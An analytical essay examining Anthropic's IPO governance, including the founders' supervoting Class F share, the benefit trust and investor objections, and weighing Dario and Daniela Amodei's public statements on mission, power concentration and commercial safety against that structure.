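Anthropic mainly argues that its founders are well suited to protect its mission. It also says that the arrangements for later years preserve flexibility if circumstances change. People familiar with the plan were blunter in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, saying the extra votes would help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders.

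The trust already insulated Anthropic from much of the pressure from outside shareholders. A hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share could not elect a majority of the board, with or without the founders' 50.1%. The Class F share adds a veto over mergers and charter changes, and it may stop investors from overriding the trust. These powers help protect the mission if the founders remain committed to it. But the share also strengthens the founders in a disagreement with the trust, and shareholder pressure does not explain why they need that.

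Investors' basic objection is that they carry most of the financial risk without a meaningful vote. According to a passage in the filing that Lichtenberg quotes, owners of Class A stock will usually be unable to "affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. The seven founders together owned about 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote. If they all reduced their holdings to the minimum, they would own about 0.2%.

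The Class F share protects founders' control more than the usual arrangement at technology companies, where founders hold stock with ten or more votes a share and lose votes as they sell or give it away. Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their stock without losing any control, so their wealth could become only weakly tied to the company's fortunes. That may suit a company that wants its leaders to put safety ahead of profit, but it is less attractive to a pension fund that wants them to care about the share price.

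Another problem is that the founders' voting majority has no fixed end date. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large holders, asks companies with unequal voting rights to end them within seven years of listing. Anthropic's founders could keep their majority for decades, as long as three of them remain.

Investors have nonetheless become used to buying stock with little voting power. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control improves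 a company, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, and investors will accept weaker votes to own a share of those companies.

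## What Dario and Daniela Amodei say about governance and mission

Anyone who buys Anthropic stock despite its weak voting rights is trusting the founders' judgment. Both Amodeis have talked publicly about the company's mission for years. Daniela mostly discusses the company's legal form and policies, while Dario more often discusses power and has said repeatedly that people in his position have too much of it.

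### Why they left OpenAI

In *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from March 2022, Daniela said seven people had left OpenAI to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI and safety. Dario said they had been making the same bet inside OpenAI and wanted an organisation that made all its strategic decisions with that bet in mind.

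His later accounts were harsher. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, he said that he and his colleagues had not felt OpenAI's leaders were serious about building the technology in the right way. In Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (June 2026), he gave distrust and dishonesty as his reasons for leaving.

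Dario pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had started out with similar promises. In the Amodeis' view, OpenAI's leaders did not live up to its stated mission. That may explain why the Amodeis wanted control of their own company. It also gives outsiders a reason not to rely on Anthropic's stated mission alone.

### The legal form and the trust

In the 2022 interview, Daniela said the founders chose to make Anthropic a public benefit corporation mainly because it gave them the most flexibility. If profit and public benefit ever conflicted, she said, it was "legally in place that the latter one would win". She added that she was not a lawyer. The law requires directors to balance the two, but it doesn't require them to put public benefit first.

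She was more careful two years later. In Stanford eCorner's February 2024 clip *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI*, she said the founders had also considered a nonprofit, a limited liability company and an ordinary corporation. They wanted to issue stock to investors and still have a social mission. If Anthropic held back a model because it was unsure of its safety, she said, the company would be "somewhat legally protected from shareholder lawsuits", though not perfectly. In 2026, both siblings spoke to Oprah Winfrey in The Oprah Podcast's *The Co-Founders of Claude AI Tell Oprah About the Impact Artificial Intelligence* and accurately described the legal duty as balancing commercial interests and the public benefit.

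Dario put less weight on the law. In 2022 he said that a structure like this often matters most for explaining a company's intentions, so that investors, employees and the outside world get what they expect. His account is probably the better one, because stockholders would find it hard to enforce the balancing duty. But expectations constrain a company only if someone can respond when it fails to meet them, and most of Anthropic's stockholders can do little except sell their shares.

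Speaking at Stanford, Daniela also said that the trust's members had no financial interest in the company and elected "a percentage of board seats". They had not yet put anyone on the board. Their first appointee, Kreps, joined in May 2024.

Daniela Amodei's later statements about trustees welcomed them to the role. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment in January 2026, she said she was "delighted to welcome Tino to the Trust". Seven months later he took a job reporting to her. When Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke had become a trustee, she described him as a valuable adviser whose judgment would help the company better anticipate and respond to AI's effects on workforces and economies. Elsewhere in that announcement, Anthropic called the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praised Bernanke's independence. It would be unfair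 to read much into this difference, because people rarely mention a new colleague's power to help dismiss others when they welcome him.

### Dario's case against leaving AI to a few people

In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Dario who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Dario replied (Fortune, 2025). He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI, and gave this as one reason he supports regulation.

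In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, after discussing authoritarian governments, Dario Amodei called AI companies "the next tier of risk". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his reasons: these companies control large data centres, know best how to use the most capable models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people a day, whom they could try to "brainwash". He concluded that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

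A month later he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, on a podcast that Fortune (2026) covered, that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was some randomness in who ended up leading these companies. He had already listed concentration of power among the serious concerns about AI in 2022.

Put together, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Decisions about advanced AI will affect nearly everyone.
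2. A few people at a few companies make many of those decisions, and nobody elected them.
3. Their companies have the means to abuse this position.
4. Nobody should hold that much power over other people without outside control.
5. So governments should regulate AI companies, and outsiders should examine how the companies govern themselves.

Most people would accept these steps, and the main objection is that Dario does not act on them. He keeps building the technology while his warnings improve his company's reputation. Quartz took the essay's thesis to be that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down, and noted that he delivered it "from a podium built out of venture capital". That thesis would apply to Dario too. The day before trading began, Combs (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* that critics thought Anthropic had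 retreated on its promises about regulation.

The siblings answer by pointing to their record. Dario told Winfrey that in 2025 he wrote a *New York Times* article against a proposed federal ban on state AI regulation, although people warned him it would ruin the company's political relationships. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. Daniela recalled getting angry emails from investors and former colleagues for supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that she said the rest of the industry opposed. The siblings risked damaging relationships by taking these positions, which is decent evidence that they mean what they say about regulation.

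The siblings' statements are weaker evidence on who should decide in the meantime. When Dario appeared on *60 Minutes*, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. One of the siblings, probably Dario, admitted to Winfrey that no company had worked out how to make everyone part of the process. Anthropic had asked members of the public to comment on the principles it trains Claude to follow, but the same sibling called that "just one small thing".

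### Whether commercial success serves safety

Both siblings have defended selling AI as a way to make it safer. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. A company needs to work with the most capable models to study their dangers and to influence its rivals.
3. Building those models takes more money than a research group could raise without selling anything.
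4. Customers will pay for models they can trust.
5. So commercial success pays for safety work and gives other companies a reason to copy it.

Dario explained the premise about other companies to Winfrey with the image of a fast train that nobody can stop but somebody can steer. Daniela gave part of the scientific case in 2022, saying that models of different sizes have different safety problems, so researchers need large ones to study. Dario also told Winfrey that some commercial activity is "genuinely necessary to fund the company". Fortune's *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* quotes him as saying that "businesses value trust and reliability". Anthropic made a similar argument in its filing. The Jerusalem Post's *'Virtuous' AI company* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as describing a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing".

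The premise about customers is the weakest. A bank will pay more for a model that gives correct answers and keeps its data private. It has much less reason to pay for a lower chance that a stranger uses the same model to help make a biological weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call such harms externalities, and markets handle them badly. Dario himself said in 2022 that AI is more fraught with externalities than a typical business, and if he was right, some of the most important safety work will never pay for itself.

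Competition makes the problem worse. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly", and wonders whether competition from less restricted Chinese models will lead American companies to rethink their guardrails. Mowshowitz found a more direct conflict in the October filing, where, by his reading, Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. Many safety researchers consider that one of the most dangerous things an AI company could do.

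Dario's reply, when the Council on Foreign Relations put it to him that a cynic would call the mission marketing, was a list of times the company had accepted a cost:

- It paid for research into the inner workings of AI models for about four years before that work had any commercial value.
- It delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and so gave up a chance at an early lead.
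- It published the first responsible scaling policy, a commitment to stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. He said other companies followed within months.

In a more recent example, Daniela told Winfrey that the founders ruled out advertising even though some investors and people inside the company wanted the revenue.

These are real sacrifices, and the delay to Claude was probably a large one. But Anthropic had no product and no public stockholders when it chose to wait. Mowshowitz estimates that it had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power by October 2026, and a six-month delay would now be much harder to afford. In September, according to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026), Dario announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing a month later that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside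 the company but would not slow down further unless the whole industry did. On *60 Minutes*, Dario answered the charge of "safety theater" by saying that people could check some of the company's claims now, while others would depend on the future. That is fair, so it is too early to tell from the record whether the company will still make large sacrifices.

### Whether the founders are the right guardians

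The claim that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped" to be stewards of the mission comes from Anthropic's filing, not from an interview with either sibling. The founders also wrote a joint letter for the listing. Anthropic introduces the letter on its website with a passage about what AI could do for science, medicine and economic growth "if managed well". The passage gives a reason to manage AI well but doesn't explain why these seven people should hold the votes.

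The argument for giving them the votes has to be put together from several places:

1. The mission will sometimes conflict with profit. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its finances in the short, medium or long term.
2. Somebody therefore needs enough power to choose the mission over profit.
3. The founders understand the technology and set up the company for this purpose.
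4. They have shown that they will risk the company for it.
5. Outside investors would be less likely to do so.
6. So the founders should hold that power.

The Amodeis' dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that they would risk the company. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The siblings told Winfrey that officials had at times claimed they could stop other companies from doing business with Anthropic at all. The founders wondered whether this would end the company, the siblings said, but they held to the refusal.

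The story also suggests how Anthropic makes its largest decisions. The siblings said the co-founders met around a table and agreed unanimously. The board may well have discussed the matter too, but the siblings did not describe its role or the trust's.

The founders' unanimity could mean that they share firm principles, or that nobody in the room was likely to tell them they were wrong. Kreps says that people in Silicon Valley live in echo chambers and sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. If she is right, the founders' sincerity is not enough, and people guarding a mission also need someone outside the group who can overrule them.

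Technical knowledge doesn't settle the matter either, since founders could advise the board without a voting majority. Good conduct in one dispute is limited evidence of how founders will act over the next twenty years, as the Amodeis' view of OpenAI suggests.

Anthropic's structure partly limits the founders' power. The trust elects most of the board, so the founders don't oversee the company alone. They also need a majority among themselves to use their shared vote, which The Jerusalem Post contrasts with SpaceX, whose own listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. This is an improvement on one-person control, but the seven founders are friends who have worked together for years, so they are a weak check on one another.

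### The pledge to give away 80% of their equity

Daniela told Winfrey that the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity fit the mission. She said the founders want AI to go well for everybody and hope to do good through philanthropy if the company succeeds.

Winfrey asked how anyone could know the founders would give 80% and not 67%. One of the siblings gave a muddled answer, saying the pledge was "probably not literally legally binding" but also that the founders had committed to it "legally", to each other and to the company. The siblings were thinking about starting a foundation but had not yet moved any stock, because they could not easily sell it. The company's public listing began to make selling easier, and each founder planned to sell about $250 million of stock in it and keep more than $17 billion.

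The pledge does not affect the founders' 50.1% vote. Giving away 80% would leave each founder with about 48 million shares, worth roughly $4 billion at the offer price. That is ten times what a founder must hold to keep a say in the Class F vote.

Giving away their ordinary Class A stock could reduce the votes the founders hold through it, but that depends on who receives the stock. A founder who gives shares to a foundation but controls how it votes them, as Dario already does for two charities, gives up little voting power.

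The pledge does more to change the founders' motives. Someone who keeps a fifth of their stock personally gains a fifth as much when the price rises, and so has less reason to put revenue ahead of safety. But $4 billion is still a fortune, and a founder who hopes to pay for cures or fight poverty with the other four-fifths could care about the share price almost as much as one who plans to keep it all.

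### Whether the founders' vote contradicts Dario's warnings

Dario says that a few unelected people should not decide AI's course alone, but he leads a company that gave seven founders a voting majority, which critics can fairly call a contradiction. He told Kamath that power over AI had concentrated almost by accident, but Anthropic created the Class F share on purpose. He also wrote that the governance of AI companies deserves scrutiny. The listing made Anthropic publish far more about itself, but public stockholders do not have enough votes to end the founders' majority.

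The more sympathetic reading is that the share protects the mission from investors, and the trust limits the founders. Without the share, the votes would have gone mostly to investment funds and other large stockholders, who are also unelected and have more reason to want profit. The trust would still choose four of the seven directors. Regulation would bind Anthropic no matter who held the votes, so Dario can consistently ask for laws that restrict every AI company and, until they exist, prefer that his co-founders hold the votes rather than Wall Street investors.

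This reading explains why investors should not control Anthropic, but not why the founders should. The company could have given the trust the power to block mergers and charter changes, or set a date for the founders' majority to end. There are reasonable arguments against giving the trust all the power, since it has been slow to fill board seats and two bodies that can block each other may be safer than one that nobody can block.

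But neither body answers to the public. Trustees choose their own successors, so if Cooper had asked who elected them, the answer would have been much the same. Dario's position is consistent if the founders' majority is a stopgap until governments act. It would be easier to believe that the majority is temporary if a rule ended it after a set number of years unless someone outside the company agreed to renew it.
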